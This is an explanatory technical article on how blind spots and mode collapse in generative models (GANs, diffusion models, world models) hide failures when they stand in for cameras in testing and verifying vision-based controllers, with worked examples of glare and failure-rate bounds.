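# Mode collapse and generator blind spots hiding controller failures

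## How can a camera-based controller be tested with generated images?

A camera-based controller uses a neural network to turn images into actions, such as a steering angle, a braking command or the next movement of a robot arm. Some of these networks compute the action directly. Others estimate a few quantities from the image, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a short formula computes the action from those. Engineers have built these controllers for cars, drones, robot arms and aircraft taxiing on the ground.

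Before a camera-based controller drives a vehicle, its developers want to know how often it fails and in what circumstances. Test drives reveal this slowly, and nobody wants to stage dangerous situations for real. Developers therefore increasingly run the controller on images from a generative model, a neural network that has learned from examples to produce new images like them. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) lists scalable simulation among the main contributions of such models to the field. But if the model never produces images with glare, for example, the test cannot show what the controller does in glare.

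### Why images make testing hard

A test needs a range of inputs to cover, and for many control problems that range is easy to write down. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated Cessna that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second, steered by a neural network that uses images from a camera on the right wing. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance *p* from the centreline and its heading error *θ*, the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. A tester can choose to cover distances up to 10 metres on either side and heading errors up to 10 degrees either way.

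The controller receives an image instead of these two numbers. Even after the researchers shrank it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the image has 128 values. If each pixel can take 256 shades, there are about 10^308 possible images, nearly all of which look like static. The tester wants only the images that the camera could record, and Katz and colleagues point out that specifying these would require defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

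Nobody has a formula for every image a camera might record in a given situation. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of emergency braking, where the set of all images with a car 5 metres ahead depends on the look of the car, the weather and everything else on the road. Equations of camera geometry work for structured scenes such as a runway approach or a marked lane, but Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, judge that they work less well in less structured ones. Another method is to take a real image and check how far small changes to its pixels can shift the controller's output. This test is precise but too narrow, since, as Katz and colleagues note, pixel noise does not include a change of light or a skid mark.

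### One turn of the loop

Take the taxiing aircraft 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight down the runway, so that *p* = 2 and *θ* = 0. The camera records the runway from there. The network reads the image and estimates both numbers, and a fixed formula converts the estimates (the hats mark them) into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

If the network reads the picture correctly, the formula gives a steering angle φ of about −1.5 degrees, a gentle turn back towards the centreline. In a short time Δt, the aircraft's position changes by vΔt sin θ and its heading θ by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where v is the speed and L, also 5 metres, is the distance between the front and back wheels. The controller updates its steering once a second. After that second, the aircraft points about 1.5 degrees inwards and has moved about 6 centimetres towards the centreline. The camera then records a new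 picture, and the cycle of state, image, action and next state repeats.

Engineers call such a run closed loop because each action affects the next image, so errors can build on one another. Suppose glare makes the network estimate that the aircraft is 2 metres off on the wrong side. The formula then steers the aircraft outwards, and the next image is taken from farther out, where the view may be less like the images the network was trained on. An open-loop test, which compares the network's answers on recorded images with the right ones, does not show this build-up. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three driving networks with nearly the same open-loop errors. When one of them, UniAD, drove in simulation using its own decisions, its prediction error rose far above the open-loop figure as it predicted further ahead.

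### Putting a generator in the camera's place

A camera image depends on the state and on conditions such as light, weather, dirt on the lens and worn paint. A generator G(s, z) imitates this using the state *s* and a latent code *z*, a vector of extra numbers, usually random, that varies the images when the state stays the same. Katz and colleagues gave *z* two components, meant to capture variations such as whether a centreline dash is in view. They fed the generator's output straight into the controller, combining the two networks into one with four inputs instead of 128. The tester can again specify the inputs by giving a range for each state variable and each component of *z*.

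A latent code normally has no physical meaning, so no one can tell which component represents glare. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a generator whose latent inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a range of *z* is a range of known conditions. Geng and colleagues instead removed *z*, arguing that wide ranges for meaningless inputs make proofs loose. Their generator produces exactly one image per state. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a generator models none of the variation in the environment. This seems right, and it makes the generator unsuitable for questions about glare.

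Three families of generator appear in this work.

Most attempts at proof have used a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a state and a random latent code and produces an image. The discriminator takes an image and its state and estimates the probability that the image is real. During training, the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. Developers then discard the discriminator, and the generator produces each image in a single pass.

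A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, developers mix real images with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To produce an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often in about fifty steps. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) point out in *StressDream* that in a common deterministic version of this procedure, the starting noise fully determines the result. The starting noise therefore serves as *z*, and in the driving model they used it consists of about a million numbers.

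An action-conditioned world model predicts what the camera will show next, given recent observations and a proposed action. Many of the current ones are diffusion models for video. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, took Veo 2, a model that makes video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. It then predicted the coming frames of four cameras from their current images and a planned sequence of robot poses. The robot's controller acts on the predicted frames, the model predicts what follows from that action, and so on round the loop. Here the model supplies the course of events as well as their look: whether a dropped bag spills, whether the car in front brakes. So it can leave out events, where a state-to-image generator can only leave out appearances. (Akinwande and colleagues and Geng and colleagues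 also write "world model", but they mean a state-to-image generator that predicts no video.)

### What the combined system can tell a tester

When the controller and generator are connected in a loop, a tester can sample runs at random, search for a failure, or try to prove that none exists. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, calls these failure probability estimation, falsification and reachability analysis. Each needs a safety rule to check runs against, such as "the aircraft stays on the runway".

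Random sampling is the simplest method. The tester draws starting states and latent codes at random, runs the loop from each and counts the runs that break the rule. Dividing failures by runs gives an estimate of the failure probability, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines as the expected share of violations when disturbances occur as often as a stated model specifies. In a generated test, the generator is that model. The Gemini Robotics Team used a version of this method that counted successes, with people scoring eight-second episodes on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The predicted success rates ranked eight versions of the controller correctly but were lower than the rates on real robots, so a generated test can also make a controller look worse than it is.

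Random sampling may never produce a rare failure, so testers can use failure search to look for one deliberately. The tester chooses a score that falls as danger rises, such as the closest distance to an obstacle, and an algorithm adjusts the starting state and the latent codes to lower the score. With a diffusion model, the algorithm adjusts the starting noise. Seo and colleagues change this noise step by step, using the gradient from a second model that assesses whether a specified event, such as a collision, occurs in the video.

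A successful search produces a counterexample, a specific run that ends in a violation and that engineers can replay. An unsuccessful search shows only that this algorithm found no violation within its budget. Neither result gives a failure rate. Searches also tend to settle on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

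Formal verification covers a whole range of cases at once. A program called a verifier takes a block of states and a block of latent codes and computes bounds guaranteed to contain every image the generator can produce from them. From those it computes bounds on every action the controller can take, then on every next state, and repeats the process for later steps. If the state bounds never overlap the unsafe region, no run from that block fails. Because the bounds are wider than the true range of states, an overlap doesn't show whether a run can fail. Each block is therefore proven safe, shown unsafe by a counterexample, or left unresolved.

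The unresolved part can be large. In the braking problem, a car must stop short of a stationary vehicle. Cai and colleagues divided the states into 10,000 cells, proved 2,669 safe, found failures by simulation in 3,463 and could not decide the remaining 3,868. With the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues later settled every cell in 1,043 GPU-hours, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 with at least one failure. Their proof holds for every latent code in the stated range, but that range may be small (Cai and colleagues held each of four latent variables within ±0.01), and the proof covers only the generator's images. Cai and colleagues write that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues write that nothing formal ties their generator to the camera it replaces.

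### What a generator can leave out

A generator's support is the set of images or events it can produce. Ideally, it would include everything the camera might record. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) formally assumes a weaker condition, that for every state and every real circumstance, some latent code gives an image that differs from the real one by at most a small amount ε. A single kind of real image with no near match violates this assumption. However, matches don't have to be common, so the assumption can hold even if only one latent code in a billion produces a given match.

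GANs are known for mode collapse, in which many latent codes yield nearly the same few images and the generator shows only part of its training data. One of the runway generators that Katz and colleagues trained seemed to draw only the stretches between the centreline dashes. Mode dropping, in which a generator never or almost never produces one kind of example from its training data, is easier to overlook because the rest of the output can still look varied. For example, a generator might produce images with sun, cloud and dusk but never rain.

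A generator has a blind spot for a condition when it cannot produce that condition, or produces it too rarely or too mildly. A condition is any circumstance that changes the image or the course of events, such as glare, a skid mark, a dead column of sensor pixels or a pedestrian stepping out. Blind spots matter for testing regardless of which training fault or data gap causes them.

- **Absent.** No latent code gives an image with a dead column of pixels, because every training image came from a working camera.
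- **Underweighted.** Fog fills one real drive in fifty but only one generated drive in five thousand.
- **Softened.** Low sun turns up as often as it should, but as a pale patch in the sky, where a real camera would lose the lane markings altogether.

In this example, the generator's support includes fog and mild low sun, but not harsh low sun or the dead column. Developers sometimes suspect such gaps in their own models. For example, *FAR-Drive* (2026), which presents a generator of multi-camera driving video, warns that the model may struggle with extreme weather and rare scenarios.

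Suppose, as an invented example, that 99 per cent of a car's runs take place in clear light and 1 per cent in glare. The controller never fails in clear light, but it fails in 20 per cent of the runs in glare. Out of 100,000 real runs, 1,000 are in glare and 200 of those fail. The other 99,000 end safely, so the true failure rate is 0.2 per cent, or one run in 500.

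## Why do generators leave out rare conditions?

A generator for the car in this example can lose the glare at any stage, from recording the training images on the first test drive to choosing which latent codes to draw for the test.

### Glare that nobody recorded

A generator learns from a fixed, finite set of recordings. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, point out that much of the theory about GANs instead assumes an endless supply of fresh images from the world. If no image in the dataset shows glare, a generator that never produces glare can match the dataset perfectly, and no objective that compares the two will count the missing glare as an error.

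A dataset can lack a rare condition by chance alone. If 1 per cent of drives meet glare, independently of one another, the probability that 200 drives include no glare is 0.99^200, about 13 per cent. But real drives come in batches. If the team records its 200 drives on 20 days, and glare affects either all of a day's drives or none of them, the probability of recording no glare rises to 0.99^20, about 82 per cent.

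Other conditions are missing because of how the data were collected rather than chance. Engineers replace a camera with a dead column of pixels before they record anything, and drivers avoid the crashes that a test of emergency braking would need. Simulator data can have the same gap. Geng and colleagues, whose generator produces one image per state, drew states uniformly from the whole range and recorded an image for each. This covers the full range of distances and speeds, but does not by itself vary the light.

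Generators can go somewhat beyond their data, for instance by putting a car from one recording on a road from another, so they may produce combinations that the data lacks. They are unlikely to produce a dead pixel column if all their training images came from working cameras, because nothing in those images resembles one.

### The price of dropping glare

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the recorded images do show glare. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a divergence, which is a measure of the difference between the distribution *P* of recorded images and the distribution *Q* of generated ones. A divergence is zero when the two distributions match, but divergences vary greatly in how heavily they penalize a missing condition.

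The traditional choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, or forward KL:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

Here *x* stands for the kind of image, clear or glare. Suppose a generator makes perfect clear images but never makes glare. *P* is 0.99 for clear and 0.01 for glare, while *Q* is 1 and 0. The glare term is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0), which is infinite, so no improvement elsewhere can make up for it. Minimising forward KL amounts to maximising the likelihood of the data. Li and Malik point out that this likelihood is a product over all training images, so one image with almost no probability sharply lowers the whole product.

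Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the generated images. These are all clear, so the sum has a single term, ln(1/0.99), or about 0.010 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The omission adds to reverse KL only by making clear images 1 per cent too common. A tiny gain in the realism of the clear images could offset that increase.

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares *P* and *Q* with their average, which here contains 99.5 per cent clear images and 0.5 per cent glare:

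½ [0.99 ln(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.005)] + ½ ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.0035 nats

The largest possible value is ln 2, about 0.69, so losing all the glare costs half a per cent of the maximum.

The same formulas give the price of making glare too rarely:

| Share of generated images with glare | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (as in the data) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 0.0032 |
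| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.0035 |
| None | infinite | 0.010 | 0.0035 |

Forward KL, the strictest of these objectives, rules out omitting a condition entirely but only weakly penalizes producing it too rarely. A generator that produces glare a hundred times too rarely incurs a penalty of 0.036 nats, and each further factor of a hundred adds less than 0.05.

These figures are for an idealised objective that sorts images into two kinds. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) shows that the divergences behave differently on raw pixels. Real and generated images each occupy thin, low-dimensional surfaces in the space of all pixel values, and two such surfaces almost never line up. When they don't, both KL divergences are infinite and JS divergence is ln 2, however close together the surfaces are. An excellent generator that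 produces glare would then score the same as one that leaves it out.

### Why GANs drop more than their objective predicts

In the original GAN, a generator that faces the best possible discriminator minimises JS divergence. This version trains badly because the generator stops receiving a useful signal once the discriminator confidently rejects its images, so developers usually change the generator's objective. *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks* (2020) credits Arjovsky and Bottou with showing that the common replacement corresponds to reverse KL minus twice the JS divergence. This gives a penalty of only about 0.003 nats for the missing glare, so the divergence is an obvious candidate cause of mode dropping.

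Ian Goodfellow, who introduced GANs with several colleagues, argues in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the choice of divergence does not explain mode collapse. He notes that GANs trained to minimise forward KL still produce only a few modes. Reverse KL favours as many modes as the network can represent, yet GANs often produce fewer. He concludes that the training procedure is mostly at fault.

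GANs leave out rare conditions partly because they can only estimate forward KL, and they do so from their own images. *Learning Implicit Generative Models by Teaching Explicit Ones* (2018) explains why this fails once a mode is missing. The estimate averages (P/Q) ln(P/Q) over generated images. In the glare example, every generated image is clear, with P/Q = 0.99, so the estimate is 0.99 × ln 0.99, or about −0.01. The true value is infinite, but the estimate makes the generator without glare look slightly better than a perfect one, which would score 0.

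Experiments fit this account. *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020) compared objectives on a toy mixture of separate clusters, where forward KL captured the most clusters and reverse KL far fewer. On Stacked MNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits into 1,000 possible modes, a GAN with a forward-KL objective captured only 466 modes on average, and the spread between runs was almost as large as the average. The choice of divergence therefore affects how many modes a generator captures, but the way a GAN estimates the divergence can cancel the benefit.

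Goodfellow attributes mode collapse to the order in which the two networks are optimized. A generator optimized fully against a fixed discriminator would map every latent code to the single image with the highest score. A discriminator optimized fully after each change in the generator would penalize this. Ordinary training alternates small steps for both networks and favours neither order, according to *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018). On a toy mixture, the generator may produce one cluster at a time and move to another when the discriminator learns to reject the current one. A developer who stops training while this is happening gets a generator that produces only the current cluster.

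*A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses "complete collapse" for the worst case, in which a generator produces only one output. The runway generator that seemed to draw only the stretches between dashes had collapsed only partially, which makes the loss easier to miss.

### What a limited discriminator cannot detect

So far the discriminator has been ideal. Real ones have a limited number of parameters, and Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that this allows a severe loss of variety to go unnoticed. Draw *m* images at random from the real distribution, and imagine a generator that reproduces those *m* images and nothing else. For a discriminator with *p* parameters, the training objective places this generator within ε of a perfect one, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), as soon as

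m ≥ c p Δ² ln(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

where *c* is a fixed constant. The other symbols come from the assumptions. The discriminator's scores enter the objective through a function whose values stay between −Δ and Δ and whose slope never exceeds L_φ, and a change in the discriminator's parameters changes its scores by at most L times as much. The plain logarithm of the original GAN breaks the first assumption, though practitioners often use a bounded version. More training images don't help the discriminator, since its size is what limits it.

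Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1 gives an *m* of about 100 million. Those images are a random sample of reality, so about a million of them would show glare. The theorem shows that the objective cannot distinguish a finite stock of images from endless variety, and conditions much rarer than one in *m* will usually be missing from that stock. It does not describe a generator that drops one particular condition.

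Some GANs compare the discriminator's average score for real images with its average score for generated ones. If scores lie between 0 and 1, leaving out the 1 per cent of images with glare can move those averages apart by at most 0.01, whatever the size of the discriminator. If a training run ends with a gap of 0.02 for other reasons, the gap doesn't show whether the generator produces glare.

The proof also leaves open whether training produces generators with so little variety. Arora and Zhang (2017) tested for this in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, using the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. If a generator has N equally likely images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a repeat. A program picked out the most similar pairs in each batch, and the researchers judged by eye whether these were duplicates. For a standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs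 of celebrities, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests the GAN could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs.

A GAN trained on small labelled photographs produced much more variety for some kinds of object than for others, a more worrying result for anyone interested in particular conditions. Its dataset held 6,000 images of each of ten kinds of object. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, but it took batches of 500 to find them for birds and ships. By the square rule, that is a hundredfold difference in variety between classes with equal amounts of data.

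Arora and Zhang also found that variety grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory suggests, though they call this a crude first test. Their models were small by current standards. A larger discriminator has a drawback. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that a good match on the training sample is guaranteed to carry over to the real distribution only if the set of possible discriminators is small enough.

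### Too few inputs, too little room

A generator's inputs and size limit the variety of its images, even when the discriminator is perfect. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a generator built from standard layers can only produce images on a countable collection of surfaces, none with more dimensions than the generator has inputs. With its two latent inputs, the runway generator can vary its images in at most two independent ways at any one position and heading. Real images vary in at least five ways, through changes in light, haze, tyre marks, dirt on the lens and the position of the nearest dash. A large enough network could approximate more of this variation by folding its surface tightly, so that neighbouring latent codes give quite different images.

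The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* illustrates limited capacity by fitting a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks. Training with forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks and puts much of its probability between them, where there are no data. Training with reverse KL fits the curve to one peak and leaves out the other. If images behave similarly, a network too small to model both clear light and harsh glare might leave out the glare under reverse KL, but under forward KL it might produce a pale haze between the two. The haze would be harder to recognise as a fault, because a tester who looked for glare would find something like it.

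### Do diffusion models lose modes?

People often say that diffusion models do not collapse, and their training partly supports this. The loss is the network's squared error in removing noise from recorded images, averaged over images and noise levels. With suitable weights on the noise levels, this loss bounds the likelihood of the data, so it resembles forward KL more than a GAN's objective does. The network also trains directly on the recordings, without a discriminator. If 1 per cent of the recordings show glare, 1 per cent of the training examples are glare images, and the network's error on each one adds to the loss.

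Because the rare condition contributes only 1 per cent of the total loss, a network with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by improving slightly on the other 99 per cent. The forward-KL column in the table shows that even an exact likelihood objective gives only a small penalty for generating too few examples of a condition. No version of the loss prevents a generator from leaving out a condition that nobody recorded.

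A diffusion model can also keep every mode but lose variation within each one. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, studied a network simple enough that they could calculate what it generates. It has one hidden layer and a skip connection, which multiplies the noisy input by a single learned number *b* and adds the result directly to the output. The model learned both clusters correctly when trained on a mixture of two. But it generated images with markedly too little variance when trained on a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern of variation as images of handwritten sevens.

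The skip connection explains the loss. In Cui and colleagues' main example, every training input is half image and half noise, and their formula for the skip connection's multiplier *b* after long training reduces to 2Λ/(1 + Λ), where Λ is the variance of the data averaged over all directions in pixel space. Real images vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most, so Λ is small. If Λ is 0.05, *b* is about 0.1, but a direction with a variance of 4 would need a multiplier of 1.6 for the best restoration. The hidden units make up some of the difference, but the model has only two in that experiment. Cui and colleagues suggest fixing *b* at a larger value instead of training it.

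Their network is far simpler than the ones in video generators, so its numbers do not apply to them. Video generators may still fail in the same way, with a mismatch between the architecture and the data narrowing the generated images without removing any mode. The model is less informative about rare classes. One of its examples has three clusters, each with a third of the data, which is a much easier case than a condition with 1 per cent. The loss function suggests that a diffusion model will tend to give a rare recorded class some probability but generate it too seldom or with too little variation. A tester who samples a few thousand runs may not be able to distinguish a condition with almost no probability from one with none.

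### How developers can remove glare after training

A trained generator may be able to produce glare that never appears in the test. Many GANs draw their latent codes from a bell curve, and codes far from the centre tend to give odd-looking images, so developers often cut off the tails. Suppose glare appears only when one component of the latent code *z* exceeds 2.33, which happens in 1 per cent of draws. Cutting off everything beyond 2 removes all of it. Glare need not lie in the tails, but a developer who cuts until the images look typical is likely to lose unusual ones. Choosing a narrow range of latent codes for a proof has the same effect.

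Diffusion models have a similar control called guidance. The model estimates the noise in an image twice, once without the prompt and once with it, and developers exaggerate the difference:

estimate = e(x) + w [e(x, c) − e(x)]

Here *c* is the prompt, *e* is the network's noise estimate and *w* is the strength, with *w* = 1 for ordinary sampling. Larger values give images that fit the prompt more obviously. Roughly speaking, they multiply the probability of each image by p(c|x)^(w−1), where p(c|x) is the probability that the prompt describes image *x*. (The match is only approximate, because guidance acts separately at each noise level.)

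Suppose the prompt "a car 5 metres ahead" fits a clear image with probability 0.9, but an image with glare, where the car is hard to see, with probability 0.3. At *w* = 5, the odds of glare fall by a factor of 3^4 = 81. Glare that should appear in one image in 100 then appears in about one in 8,000. Images in which the car is hard to see are the most important ones for a braking test.

Closed-loop tests also need fast generation, so developers may distil a slow model by training a faster "student" network to reproduce its output in a few steps. The student learns from generated images, so it inherits their gaps, including anything that guidance removed. If its training uses a discriminator or reverse KL, the penalty for dropping a condition is again small. Cui and colleagues found a related effect when they retrained their model on its own samples: the second generation had even less variance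 than the first and no meaningful structure. A student that copies the slow model's output for the same starting noise is tied to it more closely, so this result suggests a risk in distillation but doesn't measure it. The size of all these losses depends on the driving model's settings, so developers would have to measure them for each model.

### One image per state

Some researchers deliberately reduce the generator's variation to remove what loosens the bounds in formal verification. A wide latent range widens the interval for each pixel, then the interval for the controller's action, and then the set of possible next states. The bounds grow with each pass through the loop until they include unsafe states that the system would never reach.

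On four simulated tasks, Geng and colleagues compared their deterministic generator with a conditional GAN that had two latent inputs. They ran the same verifier for 20 steps with each generator, and its interval for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times wider with the GAN. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, removing the latent code alone narrowed the interval from 0.963 to 0.015. The deterministic generator also matched the simulated camera's images more closely, with errors 3.2 to 16.6 times lower.

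This comparison favours a deterministic generator because the paper defines the camera as a function that gives exactly one image for each state, so all the extra width from the GAN is spurious. On a real road, some of that width would be genuine, because the same distance to the car ahead looks different at noon and at sunset. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large variations in lighting.

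A generator that produces one image per state and is trained on squared error does best by producing an average. Suppose a patch of sky has brightness 0.6 in clear light and 1.0 in glare. If 1 per cent of the recordings have glare, the best single value is 0.604, about one shade of grey out of 256 brighter than clear sky. Geng and colleagues add a second penalty to keep the controller's action on the generated image close to its action on the real one, but that penalty is also a squared error, so it also favours an average. If the controller brakes at 0.8 of full force in clear light and 0.1 in glare, the best single value is 0.793. A proof that uses this generator could cover every distance and speed in the range without including the weak braking that occurs in glare.

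## How does a missing condition produce false confidence?

The car in the invented example fails in 0.2 per cent of its real runs, always in glare. If its developers test it with a generator that makes perfect images of clear light but never produces glare, random sampling, failure search and formal verification will all suggest that the controller is safe. The three methods differ in what they miss when the generator produces glare too rarely or too mildly.

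### Sampling measures the generator's failure rate

The developers sample 10,000 generated runs and count no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, so a careful tester reports an upper limit. If the rate were *p*, the chance of 10,000 runs without a failure would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.03 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials to get this limit is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

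The true rate is almost seven times that limit. The rule worked correctly, but it limits the failure rate of the runs the developers sampled, and those came from the generator, where the rate is zero. In 10,000 real runs they would have expected 20 failures, and the chance of seeing none would have been about two in a billion.

More runs make the problem worse. After 1,500 runs the limit is 0.2 per cent, which is still just high enough to include the true rate. After a million it is 0.0003 per cent, nearly 700 times too low. The limit approaches the generator's own rate, and no number of generated runs can show how the generator differs from the road. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where almost every resident reports no burglaries, which is good evidence that burglaries there are rare. Surveying the city next door, however thoroughly, would not show whether they are rare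 in the first city.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly researchers checked for side effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. Testing for glare failures with a generator that produces no glare is like running a large trial in which nobody checks for the side effect.

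The table compares four generators, all of which produce perfect images of clear light. The softened generator produces glare as often as it occurs on the road, but the glare is so mild that the controller fails in only 1 per cent of glare runs instead of 20 per cent.

| Glare in the generator | Failure rate in generated runs | Failures expected in 10,000 runs | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
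| As on the road | 0.2% | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| Softened | 0.01% | 1 | 37% |
| Underweighted (0.01% of runs) | 0.002% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The generator that underweights glare produces, on average, one glare run in 10,000, and the controller fails in one out of five of those. A million runs would contain about 20 failures and give an estimated failure rate of 0.002 per cent, which is accurate for the generator but a hundred times below the true rate. The developers would at least see that the failures happen in glare, and if they knew how common glare is on the road, they could reweight the result.

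### Search can reach rare images but not absent ones

A failure search adjusts the latent code *z* directly, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare value to be drawn at random. Suppose glare appears only when one component of *z* exceeds 3.72, which happens in one draw in 10,000 from a standard bell curve. A search that starts at 0 and moves in steps of 0.1 reaches the glare in 38 steps if each step lowers the safety score a little, for instance because the sky brightens and the car brakes slightly later. If the glare appears abruptly, the score can't guide the search until then, and the search may do little better than random draws.

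If the generator cannot produce glare, a search of its images cannot find the failures that glare causes. Searching for longer, or using a method that steers a world model towards collisions, does not help, because every image tried is still one that the generator can make. The search ends with "no failure found", as it might for a controller that copes well with glare.

Importance sampling uses a search to estimate a failure rate faster. The tester draws dangerous runs more often than the generator would, then weights each run by the generator's probability of producing it divided by the tester's probability of drawing it. With a generator that underweights glare, a tester might draw half of 10,000 runs in glare and see 1,000 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002/10,000, which is 0.002 per cent again. The estimate still matches the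 generator's failure rate because the weights use the generator's probabilities.

The same limit applies to tests that skip images and model the perception system's errors directly. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses adaptive sampling to reach rare violations and assumes for simplicity that the perception system's outputs are the only random part of a run. Once that system reports an obstacle ahead, the braking and its effect are deterministic. If the error model gives an error zero probability, that error can't contribute to the estimate.

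### A proof covers only the images that the generator can make

Formal verification treats every latent code in the verified range equally, however unlikely it is. A generator that omits glare or makes it milder than in reality therefore weakens a proof, but one that only produces glare too rarely does not, as long as the codes for glare lie inside that range.

Akinwande and colleagues call a system safe if it avoids every unsafe state and reaches its goal under every condition in a set Ξ, which covers things like lighting and weather. The gap enters when a generator replaces the camera, because a set Z of latent codes then replaces Ξ, and "every condition" comes to mean every code in Z. Since their codes are physical quantities, a reader can at least check which conditions Z contains. If Z contains only a range of lighting, the proof does not cover a dirty lens.

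A verifier that uses the generator without glare could therefore prove that the car in the example never fails. The proof would be correct for the images that generator can produce, but the car would still fail in one real run in 500. The runway guarantee of Katz and colleagues is also conditional on its generator.

### How far apart can the two failure rates be?

Let *P* be the distribution of runs with the real camera and *Q* the distribution of runs with the generator. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. As Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, sets out, this equals half the sum of all the differences:

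TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

"The run breaks the safety rule" is one such event, so

|real failure rate − generated failure rate| ≤ TV(P, Q)

For the generator without glare, clear runs are one percentage point too common and glare runs one point too rare. Half the sum of these differences is 0.01, so the real failure rate can be at most one point above the generated one. Adding this point to the rule-of-three limit raises it from 0.03 to 1.03 per cent. The new limit is much looser, but the real rate is below it. The actual error is 0.2 points, and it would reach one point if the controller failed in every glare run.

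Some methods include an allowance of this kind. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) assumes that the true failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, then calculates how confident a tester can be that a limit from simulated runs also holds for real ones. But testers cannot estimate α from simulated runs, and developers who haven't noticed that glare is missing will probably choose too small a value.

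*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) estimates the gap between simulation and reality from real measurements of each subsystem, then carries the discrepancies through to an upper limit on the failure probability of the whole system. It uses an upper limit because underestimating failures is typically much worse than overestimating them. The limits were larger than safety-relevant applications typically require, though the method's developers still consider them useful as a check before expensive real-world testing. The method also can't account for conditions missing from its measurements, so unmeasured glare doesn't raise the limit.

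### From one image to a whole run

Developers are more likely to compare single images than whole runs, so a bound that starts from images is useful. Suppose that in every state the distribution of generated images is within total variation distance *d* of the camera's, and that each image depends only on the current state.

Start a real run and a generated run from the same state. For two distributions at distance *d*, there is a way of drawing from both at once so that the two images are identical with probability at least 1 − d. If the first images match, the controller takes the same action in both runs and the next states are the same too, so the second images again match with probability at least 1 − d. The two runs therefore stay identical for T images with probability at least (1 − d)^T, which gives

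TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^T

The taxiing aircraft's controller reads one image a second for 16 seconds. With *d* = 0.01 and *T* = 16, the bound is about 0.15, so a failure rate of zero on generated images would be compatible with a real rate of about 15 per cent. The braking problem has 238 steps, so the same *d* gives a bound of 0.91, which is nearly useless.

*RECREG* (2026), a method for overriding unsafe actions in reinforcement learning, deals with this by dividing the total allowed error by the number of steps and requiring its model's error at each step to stay within that limit. To keep the error in the braking problem below 0.1 per cent, *d* would have to be about four in a million.

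The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because Kontorovich gives an example in which it is exact. In that example, one distribution produces an event independently with a small probability at each step, and the other never produces it. Glare would fit this example if it appeared at random from image to image and the generator never produced it.

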